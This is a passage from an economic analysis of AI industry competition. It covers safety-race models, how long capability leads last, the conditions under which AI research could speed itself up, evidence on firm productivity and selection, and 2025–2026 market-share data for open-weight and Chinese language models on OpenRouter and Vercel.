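The factor of 3 comes from adding up what each type of developer wins against a safe rival and against an unsafe one. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 1/2. An unsafe developer wins sooner, and it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, for a total of 3/2.

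If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety without being told to. Between the thresholds, everyone would be better off with safety, but competition favours unsafe development, so regulation helps. This range grows with the number of developers, since one unsafe developer is enough to win the race. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues find that speed is better for everyone and that safety rules do harm. In long races, developers can be too careful, and a regulator would do better to encourage some risk.

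These last two conclusions depend on whose welfare counts. The model adds up the developers' earnings, and even a version in which they share the losses from a disaster leaves out everyone outside the race. If an accident could harm millions of bystanders, there would be a case for safety rules at a much lower level of risk. The model also assumes that accidents never lengthen the race, although a serious one might delay the whole industry.

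A developer's choice depends on how close it believes a decisive lead to be. A company that expects one within three years has the incentives of a short race, even if no such lead turns out to be possible.

### How long leads last today

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 161 in April 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

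OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on this index for 352 days from March 2023, and no model since has held it for 100. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Even if a leading model with 50 percent of the market grew 10 percent a month relative to its rivals, its share would reach only 54 percent in seven weeks.

The leading company changes less often than the leading model, because developers often replace their own best model. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI had the leading model from August 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. By the same arithmetic, ten months in the lead would raise a share of 50 percent to about 73 percent. But the margins were often tiny, and Epoch counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5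 Pro, well inside the margin of error.

Rivals outside the leading group catch up within months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. At the recent pace, 8 points is about six months of progress, so four months may be an underestimate. In October 2025 the lag was about three months, so there is no sign that copying is getting faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble furniture.

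Estimates of how far a single model lags can vary just as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, on which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months before it.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. This may be the most important of these lags if Christiano is right that a country is more likely than a company to pull decisively ahead. A seven-month lead falls within the range Kokotajlo considers dangerous, but that range applies only once progress is far faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution.

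So far, the industry looks most like a case of fast growth shared by many developers. The main reason to doubt this is that these measures count models only once they are released. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and selected partners were using it before its public release. A developer that kept its best systems private for longer, as Kokotajlo imagined, could be further ahead than public rankings suggest.

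### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Shared growth could give way to a runaway lead if better AI made AI research faster, which produced better AI still. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration. By that they mean progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

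$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

Here r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort increases by 1 percent. Algorithmic efficiency is how far a given amount of computing power goes in training a model. r is estimated at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index, and k, which is about 6.5, measures how strongly the index responds to efficiency.

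With these values, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. If each point increased research effort by 15 percent, a 0.065-point rise would increase effort by about 1 percent, just enough to produce another 1 percent gain in efficiency. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if each point increases research effort by more than about 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point gain in model capability has recently raised productivity by about 9 percent. Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points between February 2025 and May 2026. At the start of that period, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. A rate of 15 percent a point would have required a more than ninefold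 gain.

Even 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and research needs computing power as well as labour. In another survey, by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even the top of that range, a doubling, would be only about 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

The threshold is uncertain too. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year. At that rate, r roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be high enough. The 9 percent figure is also an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have been worth more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but could soon become so.

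Some people at the leading companies think the process has already begun. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In May, Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028. The evidence Cunningham and colleagues cite for this view includes Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

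This is good evidence that AI contributes more to research than it did a year ago, though most of it comes from companies that benefit if people believe it. It does not show that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Even Clark's forecast could come true without a self-sustaining acceleration, because new ideas would still become harder to find after AI replaced every researcher. Forecasters METR surveyed in August 2025 were more cautious about acceleration, giving an 8 to 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029.

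Several bottlenecks could stop the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, or confine it to certain kinds of work. AI may speed up only some parts of research, in which case the other parts would come to limit progress. Gains can also run out, since a program already running at half its maximum efficiency can at most double its speed. Progress might be rapid in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but much slower in the messier work that most customers pay for. A developer could then be far ahead in AI research without having a better product.

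Computing power is a particularly important limit on a single leader. Many past improvements in algorithms worked best, or only, in very large training runs. A project that discovered much better methods might have to wait for more chips before it could use them fully, giving its rivals time to copy them. Chips also need data centres, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But a company with better models can earn more and buy more chips. The 15 percent threshold leaves out this second feedback loop, which is slower but would help a leader stay ahead.

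If progress accelerated, a lag of a few months would leave a rival's product much further behind the leader's than it does now. At the recent pace, a four-month lag amounts to about 5 points on Epoch's index. At four times that pace, it would amount to about 21 points, the difference between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.

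## Evidence from firms: how slowly productive firms displace unproductive ones

If we know how much faster one competitor grows than another, we can calculate how their market shares will change, but we can't infer the size of that growth advantage from a lead in efficiency. Ordinary industries provide the longest record of how much faster efficient competitors grow. Economists have argued about this since the 1950s, and in recent decades they have had data on individual factories. Efficient firms tend to outlast and outgrow wasteful ones, but the tendency is weak enough that badly run firms can survive alongside them for years.

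### Why markets might select efficient firms

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profits, although few managers could say what would maximise theirs. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that markets can produce sensible results even when managers lack this knowledge, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that lose money disappear, whatever reasoning was behind their decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might mistake them for good planners.

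Under this kind of selection, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, so if every firm in an industry is wasteful, the least wasteful ones prosper.

A lucky firm can also look like a well-run one. Alchian used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. One player in each pair takes the lead on the first toss, and the pair stops when the two players are level again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore be well run, or it may be one of the few lucky survivors among many that started.

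Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that if markets remove firms that don't maximise profits, economists can treat the survivors as if they did. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews later attempts to prove this. In Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's 1982 model, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, so the most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate. But prices in the model are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, so the same kind of firm is the fittest throughout.

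When prices can change, a firm's growth can undo its own advantage. An AI company might have the cheapest method because it runs on a type of chip that few others want. As the company expands, it bids up the price of those chips, and a rival with a different method becomes more profitable. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that such a market may never reach a stable state, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

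Maximising profit can also reduce a firm's chances of survival. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms whose owners decide how much of the earnings to withdraw. If a firm maximises what it pays its owners over time, with later payments given less weight, it keeps only a limited reserve, and a run of losses eventually exhausts it. A firm that hoards cash can last longer but serves its owners worse.

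Outside investors could speed up selection by refusing money to wasteful firms. But they have to recognise which firms are wasteful, so the question becomes whether markets select investors with accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that they do under certain conditions. The main one is that markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible event. In the simplest case, each trader's long-run fate depends on a survival index:

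$$s = \ln\beta - \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here β is a trader's patience, the weight they give to next year relative to this year. The p's are the true probabilities of the possible events, and the q's are the trader's estimates of them. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are accurate and grows as they get worse. The trader with the highest index ends up with nearly all the wealth.

Suppose some event happens in 60 percent of years. Ana knows this, while Ben thinks the chance is 50 percent. Ben's error lowers his index by 0.020, so if the two are equally patient, Ana's wealth grows about 2 percent a year relative to his. If she starts with 1 percent of their combined wealth, she needs about 228 years to reach half. But if Ana's β is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.98, his greater patience raises his index by 0.031 relative to hers, which is more than his error lowers it, and he ends up with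 almost all the wealth. Ana falls behind because she saves less, just as the firm that spent on hospitals every year fell behind its rival.

If markets are incomplete, accurate traders can lose out to equally patient traders whose beliefs are less accurate. Optimists may bid up the price of an asset until accurate traders prefer to spend their money now instead of investing it. That choice is rational, but their wealth shrinks because they save less. A wasteful company can then survive for a long time because its overconfident backers still have the money to fund it.

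### How large the gaps are

Economists usually compare factories by total factor productivity, which is output relative to all measured inputs, such as labour, machinery and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reviews the evidence on why productivity differs between businesses. In Syverson's own study of American manufacturing, the plant at the 90th percentile of its narrowly defined industry made, on average, 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In many industries the gap was well above two to one.

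The gaps in China and India are much larger than the American one. Syverson cites research by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow that found average ratios of more than five to one in both countries. This difference suggests that institutions have a lot to do with how long an inefficient plant lasts, because if the gap were only the inefficiency that any industry has to tolerate, it should be similar across countries. Differences in the data may explain part of the contrast.

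These gaps persist, but individual plants change position. Typically, 60 to 80 percent of a plant's productivity lead or lag remains a year later. If the same fraction carries over every year, half of the lead or lag disappears in one and a half to three years. The true time is probably longer, because errors in the data make positions look less stable than they are. An industry can keep the same spread between more and less productive plants for decades while many of the less productive ones improve and some of the more productive ones get worse.

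Syverson uses a simple model to explain how firms of very different productivity can coexist permanently. Would-be entrants pay a cost before they learn how productive they will be, and they stay only if they can cover their fixed costs. In one version of the model, a firm with productivity A and L workers makes a profit of

$$\pi = A\sqrt{L} - wL - f$$

where w is the wage and f is the fixed cost. The square root means that each extra worker adds less revenue than the one before. If w is 1 and f is 25, a firm with productivity of 10 just breaks even with 25 workers. A firm with productivity of 20 hires 100 workers and takes in four times the revenue. It makes a good profit but stops growing at that point, because another worker would cost more than he brought in.

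How much the more productive firm grows depends on how quickly the returns to size fall. If revenue rose with L to the power 0.9 instead of 0.5, a firm twice as productive as another would be about a thousand times as large. This matters for AI because serving one more customer of a software service often costs little. If customers also want much the same thing, a firm with a modest lead in productivity could win most of the market. Returns fall faster if customers have different needs or if the computing power to serve them is scarce.

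In the model, barriers to entry also protect weak firms. Newcomers enter until their expected profit just covers the cost of entering. If a licence or a large initial investment raises that cost, fewer newcomers enter, and less productive firms stay in business.

Some of the differences come from management. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen's team interviewed managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored the firms on 18 management practices without telling the managers. Moving from a quarter to three quarters of the way up the management ranking corresponded to 3.2 to 7.5 percent higher productivity. The same move up the productivity ranking is a difference of 32 percent, so management practices account for at most about a quarter of that gap.

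Family firms whose founders had passed control to their eldest sons were worse managed, and Britain and France had many poorly managed firms. Firms facing more competition were better managed. Competition could produce this pattern by closing badly run firms or by pushing their managers to improve. In the second case the badly run firms survive, like the laggards that learn in Lo and Zhao's model.

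### Selection for profit

Most studies measure a plant's output by its revenue because they have no record of how much it physically made. So a plant that faces little local competition can look productive because it charges high prices. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) avoided this problem by studying nearly uniform products, such as concrete, bread and petrol, for which the American manufacturing census recorded both quantities and prices.

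They found that plants that produced more from the same inputs tended to charge less. Suppose one bakery makes 110 loaves from the same inputs that another uses to make 100, but charges 10 percent less per loaf. The first bakery is 10 percent more efficient, yet its revenue is 1 percent lower. A study that measured productivity by revenue would rank it slightly behind the second.

Foster and colleagues separated efficiency from demand and found that each helped a plant survive. Earlier studies had understated both effects by mixing them. Survival depends on profit, and a plant can profit by producing cheaply or by having customers who will pay more. A bakery with a good location can outlive a more efficient one across town. Young plants also charged lower prices than established ones, so measuring their productivity by revenue understated their efficiency. A new AI company that sells cheaply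 to win its first customers could look less efficient than it is for the same reason.

These results also fit the broader evidence. According to Syverson, more productive businesses are more likely to survive in nearly every country, period and industry that researchers have studied. But this selection for efficiency acts through profit, so anything else that affects profit can strengthen, weaken or reverse it in a particular case.

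### How weakly growth follows productivity

To displace their rivals, more productive firms must take sales from them as well as survive. Giovanni Dosi and his co-authors found in manufacturing data from France, Germany, Britain and the United States that a firm's productivity relative to its rivals explains only a small part of the differences in firm growth. Changes in a firm's productivity explain more than its level does.

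Even a small effect of productivity on growth could decide a contest if it lasted long enough, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over time. Suppose productivity lets one firm grow 2 percentage points a year faster than a rival of the same size, and luck typically moves the difference in their growth by 20 points each year. After n years, the productive firm's advantage is 2n points, while the typical effect of luck is 20√n points. The two are equal after 100 years. The more productive firm is ahead in 54 percent of cases after one year, and in only 69 percent after 25 years.

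Few firms keep the same productivity advantage for 25 years, let alone 100, so luck would decide many such contests. But the time it takes for an advantage to match the typical effect of luck falls with the square of the advantage. If AI raised the productive firm's advantage from 2 points a year to 20, that time would fall from 100 years to one.

In the United States, however, workers were shifting to more productive firms more slowly before AI. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and their co-authors studied why workers were moving between American businesses less than they used to. They found that productivity had become more volatile since the 1980s, which should have given firms more reason to expand or shrink, but that firms were adjusting their employment less in response. A business that became more productive hired fewer extra workers than a similar business would have a generation earlier,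 and one that became less productive shed fewer.

Economists disagree about why productive firms displace unproductive ones so slowly. Firms with market power may prefer to keep the gains from an improvement as profit rather than cut prices to win customers. Hiring, firing and building may have become more expensive, partly because of regulation. Switching suppliers takes effort, and customers often have to break a contract or retrain staff to do it. Young firms may be unable to borrow enough to expand as fast as their productivity would justify.

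AI may weaken some of these frictions. An AI agent could compare suppliers and move a customer's records in an afternoon, which would make switching easier. A cloud-based AI service can expand without hiring many people if it can get computing power. But AI would not by itself shorten a licensing procedure, end a long contract or make a regional monopoly cut its prices.

### Whether AI has started to speed this up

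It is early to look for firms that have closed because their rivals used AI. At the start of 2024, only about 5 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Many more do now, but a firm that started using AI recently has had little time to take customers from its rivals, who can adopt the same tools in the meantime.

*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and co-authors, 2024) uses employees' CVs to estimate how much American firms invested in AI during the 2010s, before chatbots spread. Firms that invested more increased their sales and employment faster, mostly through new products, and this growth was concentrated among firms that were already large. This fits the finding that demand, as well as efficiency, helps firms survive. It also suggests that AI can help some firms pull ahead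 without making their existing work much cheaper.

The best recent data come from software, where AI tools spread early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They compared the two groups' output at each stage from writing code to releasing a finished version. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

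| Measure of output | Output relative to developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since an AI tool can write a hundred lines where ten would do. But commits also rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next, which is low and means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other.

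If the AI's output X and human effort H count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

for the output Y of a single stage. Start with X and H both equal to 1. Doubling X while H stays the same raises Y by only 21 percent, and even an unlimited amount of X would raise it by no more than 26 percent. A software company with a much better coding tool might therefore have only a small lead in finished products.

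That changes if a company can automate the review too. It would then escape the limit that holds back its rivals, and that advantage would add to the pressure Hendrycks describes to drop human checks.

Results from other studies of GitHub are less consistent. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that monthly commits rose by 36 percent in projects where coding agents were the first AI tool. Where developers had already used AI in their code editors, the rise was 3 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. The code became more complex in both groups, by 35 and 43 percent, which could make it harder to maintain. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no reliable jump in commits after open-source projects adopted AI. Activity had already been rising before adoption.

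Part of the difference may be that Demirer and colleagues followed people, who can start new projects, while these two studies followed projects. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a developer with 2.8 times as many commits across 1.5 times as many projects still makes nearly twice as many commits per project. Developers may also adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for that by matching developers on earlier activity, and they found no such effect when they applied the same method to tools without AI.

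Developers are clearly using AI tools to write code. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. It adds that such counts do not show how much more usable software resulted.

Displacement depends on whether customers move. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a larger share of them failed to find a modest audience. Either many of these apps are poor or people need longer to discover the good ones, and the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

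Developing apps more efficiently has therefore led to little visible displacement so far. One reason may be that almost anyone can buy the same tools. The tools raised output most among the developers who had been least active, which would tend to narrow the gaps between competitors.

But the study leaves out much of the industry, including software that companies sell to other companies or write for themselves. If a firm used AI to replace a program it had been renting, its supplier would lose revenue, but no new app would appear in app stores. This kind of displacement could be among the first to matter.

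Other online markets already show different outcomes. Demirer and colleagues cite two studies. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. The other study found that AI greatly increased the supply of images on a stock-image marketplace and crowded out established sellers. Buyers can judge an image at a glance and have no reason to buy the next one from the same seller, so stock images lack most of the frictions that protect an inefficient factory or an old accounting program.

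## Evidence from the market for language models

Software developers can rent a language model by the token and replace it with another in minutes, sometimes by changing a single line of code. Prices are public, independent testers score the models, and dozens of companies compete to supply them. This market has few of the frictions that protect an old factory from competitors, so it is the closest real test of whether cheaper AI systems displace expensive ones. In 2025 cheaper models made little lasting headway. In 2026 they took much of the traffic on the platforms that publish figures, but most of the money still went to more expensive models.

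### A large discount and a small share

The most detailed data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models from many suppliers through one connection. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a separate study from the one on GitHub, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined OpenRouter's published figures with usage records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They measured model quality with Artificial Analysis's index of eight tests, including coding, mathematics and graduate-level science.

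The market was easy to enter. During 2025 the number of models on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, and the number of companies that run models for customers rose from 27 to 90. The lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. But buyers kept moving to better models, so the average price they paid for input stayed near $1 per million tokens throughout 2025.

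Demirer and colleagues estimated that open-weight models cost about 87 percent less than closed models with equal scores and similar features.

Most buyers turned down the discount. The paper's introduction puts the open-weight share of tokens consistently below 30 percent, but its own weekly series rises from 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then falls back to 25 percent in December. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) separately found a share of 15 to 30 percent between May and September, which fits the introduction's figure. Demirer and colleagues attribute the late-year decline to closed models from Elon Musk's company xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, which was itself fast and cheap.

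The most-used models changed quickly. The top ten in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of tokens, and none had existed in February. The leading supplier also changed, from Anthropic to Google to xAI. But some of this turnover was suppliers replacing their own models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it took over the traffic of Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost token for token and hardly affected other suppliers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model that was not among the most capable, took little visible traffic from its rivals. People seem to have put it to new uses instead.

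In December, 90 percent of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on the index, although the best available scored above 0.7, so buyers were not simply choosing the best model either. Their needs differed by task. The models people used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation.

Companies hosting the same open-weight model charged different prices for it. Demirer and colleagues used these differences to estimate a price elasticity of about 1.1, which means that a host that halved its price could expect to process a little over twice as many tokens. If only price mattered, the cheapest host would get nearly all the business. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability, which partly explains why customers don't all choose the cheapest, and OpenRouter's software makes part of the choice for them.

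This elasticity describes competition between hosts of the same model. It doesn't measure how readily customers switch models, or how much total use grows when all prices fall. A later version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* repeats the 90 percent discount, but its abstract no longer includes the elasticity.

The Azure records suggest that many firms rarely compare models. In a typical month, more than half of firms used only one. Most of those that used several still did over 90 percent of their work with a single model.

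### Whether buyers were wasting money

Nagle and Yue estimated how much this apparent reluctance cost customers. For each closed model in use during the summer of 2025, they looked for an open-weight model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less, then calculated what customers would have saved by switching. GPT-4.1, for example, cost $2.00 per million tokens and scored 0.67 on a test of graduate-level science. Qwen 235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, cost $0.18 and scored 0.75, but it had far fewer users.

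Switching all such traffic would have cut spending on OpenRouter by about 71 percent. Nagle and Yue applied that percentage to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion and got $24.8 billion in forgone savings for 2025. With other estimates of the market's size and the percentage saved, the result ranged from $20 billion to $48 billion.

These figures are savings only if the benchmarks measure what customers need. Nagle and Yue list other possible reasons customers pay more, such as switching costs, security concerns, not knowing about newer models, and quality that benchmarks don't measure. They say they cannot separate these reasons.

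A fairly small difference in unmeasured quality could justify a large difference in price, for example when checking the work is expensive, as it was for lease reviews. Suppose a closed model costs $1.20 per attempt at a programming task and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while an open-weight model costs 20 cents and succeeds 80 percent of the time. If an engineer also spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt, a finished task costs an average of $12.44 with the closed model and $12.75 with the open-weight one. A customer would be right to pay six times as much per attempt for a success rate ten percentage points higher. This argument doesn't apply to bulk translation that nobody checks.

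Much of the money went to models that people used for programming. Nagle and Yue estimate that in one week of September 2025, Anthropic received $2.70 million of the about $4.3 million spent on the ten largest suppliers' models. Anthropic's models had been programmers' favourites until shortly before then. The study's coding benchmark consists of competition problems, which are quite different from changing a large existing program. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the most impressive advantages of the best closed models don't show up on public benchmarks. Demirer and colleagues report that many customers kept using Claude 3.7 after Anthropic released Claude 4, which had better scores. Either the old model suited some of them better or they hadn't got round to switching.

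Unmeasured quality probably doesn't explain everything. Nagle and Yue note that customers could have made some of the same savings by moving to newer and cheaper closed models, often from the supplier they already used. Inattention and switching costs can explain why they didn't, but distrust of open-weight models or of Chinese companies cannot. In Eastwood, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, Nagle describes companies that have built and refined systems around one closed model, and he expects switching to be costly at first even where it saves money in the end. The $24.8 billion does not subtract these costs, so it is better read as the combined cost of everything the benchmarks leave out than as money buyers wasted.

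### The reversal of 2026

Within months, cheap models were handling far more of the traffic on OpenRouter. Chinese models, most of them open-weight, averaged 11 percent of it in 2025. In 2026 they have had more than 30 percent every week since early February, according to CNBC figures in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. An OpenRouter employee said they cost 60 to 90 percent less than American models. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions.

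The weekly figures for the autumn come from four news reports: Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026); Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*; and etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026).

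| Week in 2026 | Chinese models (trillion tokens) | American models (trillion tokens) | All of OpenRouter (trillion tokens) | Chinese share, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 | 48% |
| 5–11 October | 86.7 | 19.0 | 172 | 50% |
| 16–22 November | 111.2 | 19.2 | 210 | 53% |
| 23–29 November | 165.9 | 13.9 | 252 | 66% |

The two national columns don't add up to the total because they appear to cover only the top models in OpenRouter's ranking, which in late November meant the top nine. The American figure for the last week, 13.94 trillion, equals the combined total for the two American models that DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* lists in fifth and sixth place, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model from the American chipmaker Nvidia processed another 4.33 trillion but fell just outside the top nine.

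The Chinese shares in the table are therefore minimums, and the American totals are also too low. In the week to 22 November, about 80 trillion tokens went to models in neither column. For the following week, etnet reports that Chinese models processed 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones, but this figure compares seven Chinese models with only two American ones. The American total fell by 27 percent that week, partly because a third American model had dropped out of the top nine.

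Chinese suppliers' lead is much smaller in requests than in tokens. In the week of 5 to 11 October, they received 48 percent of requests, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3 percent, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). In tokens, the Chinese lead that week was more than four to one. The cut-off in the ranking accounts for some of the difference. Developers may also be sending Chinese models longer requests, such as those from coding agents, which reread the same files and instructions at every step. About 90 percent of the tokens that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed in September were text the host had already stored from an earlier request, Yicai Global reports.

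With these cautions, we can estimate a growth advantage from the change in the odds, as in the earlier formula. If the 11 percent average for 2025 stands for the middle of that year, the September figures come 14.3 months later:

$$s = \frac{\ln(61.2/65.8) - \ln(11/89)}{14.3} \approx 0.14 \text{ a month}$$

At that rate, the odds that a token goes to a Chinese model double every five months. The calculation assumes a constant advantage and counts every unranked model in September as non-Chinese, though the 11 percent seems to cover all traffic. The rate also depends on the week used, and the same method gives 0.13 for the week to 22 November and 0.16 for the next.

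CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) offers a better comparison because it uses the top nine at both the start and the end of the period. The Chinese share of that group's tokens rose from 15 to 52 percent in the year to April 2026, which implies an advantage of 0.15 a month. Over that year, the Chinese laboratories' tokens grew 39-fold, while everyone else's grew about sixfold.

If the advantage stayed at 0.14, Chinese models would go from half of the traffic to 90 percent in about 16 months. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the open-weight share was also rising quickly in 2025 until one popular closed model appeared. The lead has continued to change hands in 2026. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places. By mid-September the most-used model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6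 Luna, and in October Chinese models again held the top five. By the last week of November one DeepSeek model was processing 100 trillion tokens, about 40 percent of the platform's traffic.

The reversal may also help explain why buyers had paid more in 2025. Open-weight models remained several months behind the best closed ones, but they improved in absolute terms, and for many tasks that may be what matters. A customer who needs an AI to sort invoices has no use for a better model once a cheap one does it reliably. Developers told Yicai Global that Chinese models could already do most application work and that only complex tasks justified paying tens of times more. If so, fast capability growth helps cheap models that lag behind, because they can do more tasks each year even if they never catch up. But habit and inattention could also have delayed the change, and the traffic data do not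 distinguish customers for whom a cheap model has just become good enough from customers who have just noticed that it is.

### Who earns the money

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter and publishes data on both spending and tokens. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 13 percent in April 2026 to 56 percent in August. That is a growth advantage of 0.54 a month, nearly four times the estimate for Chinese models on OpenRouter. But open-weight models received only 14 percent of spending in August, so the average token from a closed model cost almost eight times as much as one from an open-weight model.

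Anthropic, the most expensive large supplier, received 64 percent of spending in August and at least 61 percent in every month since December. So the surge in open-weight traffic did not noticeably reduce its share.

Anthropic's customers economised largely by switching to its cheaper models. Between July and August, the share of the gateway's spending that went to Anthropic's expensive Claude Fable 5 fell from 13.2 to 4.9 percent. Nine in ten of the teams that used Fable 5 cut back, and more of them moved to Claude Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token, than to any other model. Anthropic thus kept customers that one of its products lost, as Microsoft did with its browsers.

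Buyers also moved to more expensive models when they thought the models were worth the price. GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet two days after it arrived on the gateway it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models. In its first 12 days it took in more than twice as much as the equally priced Claude Fable 5.1.

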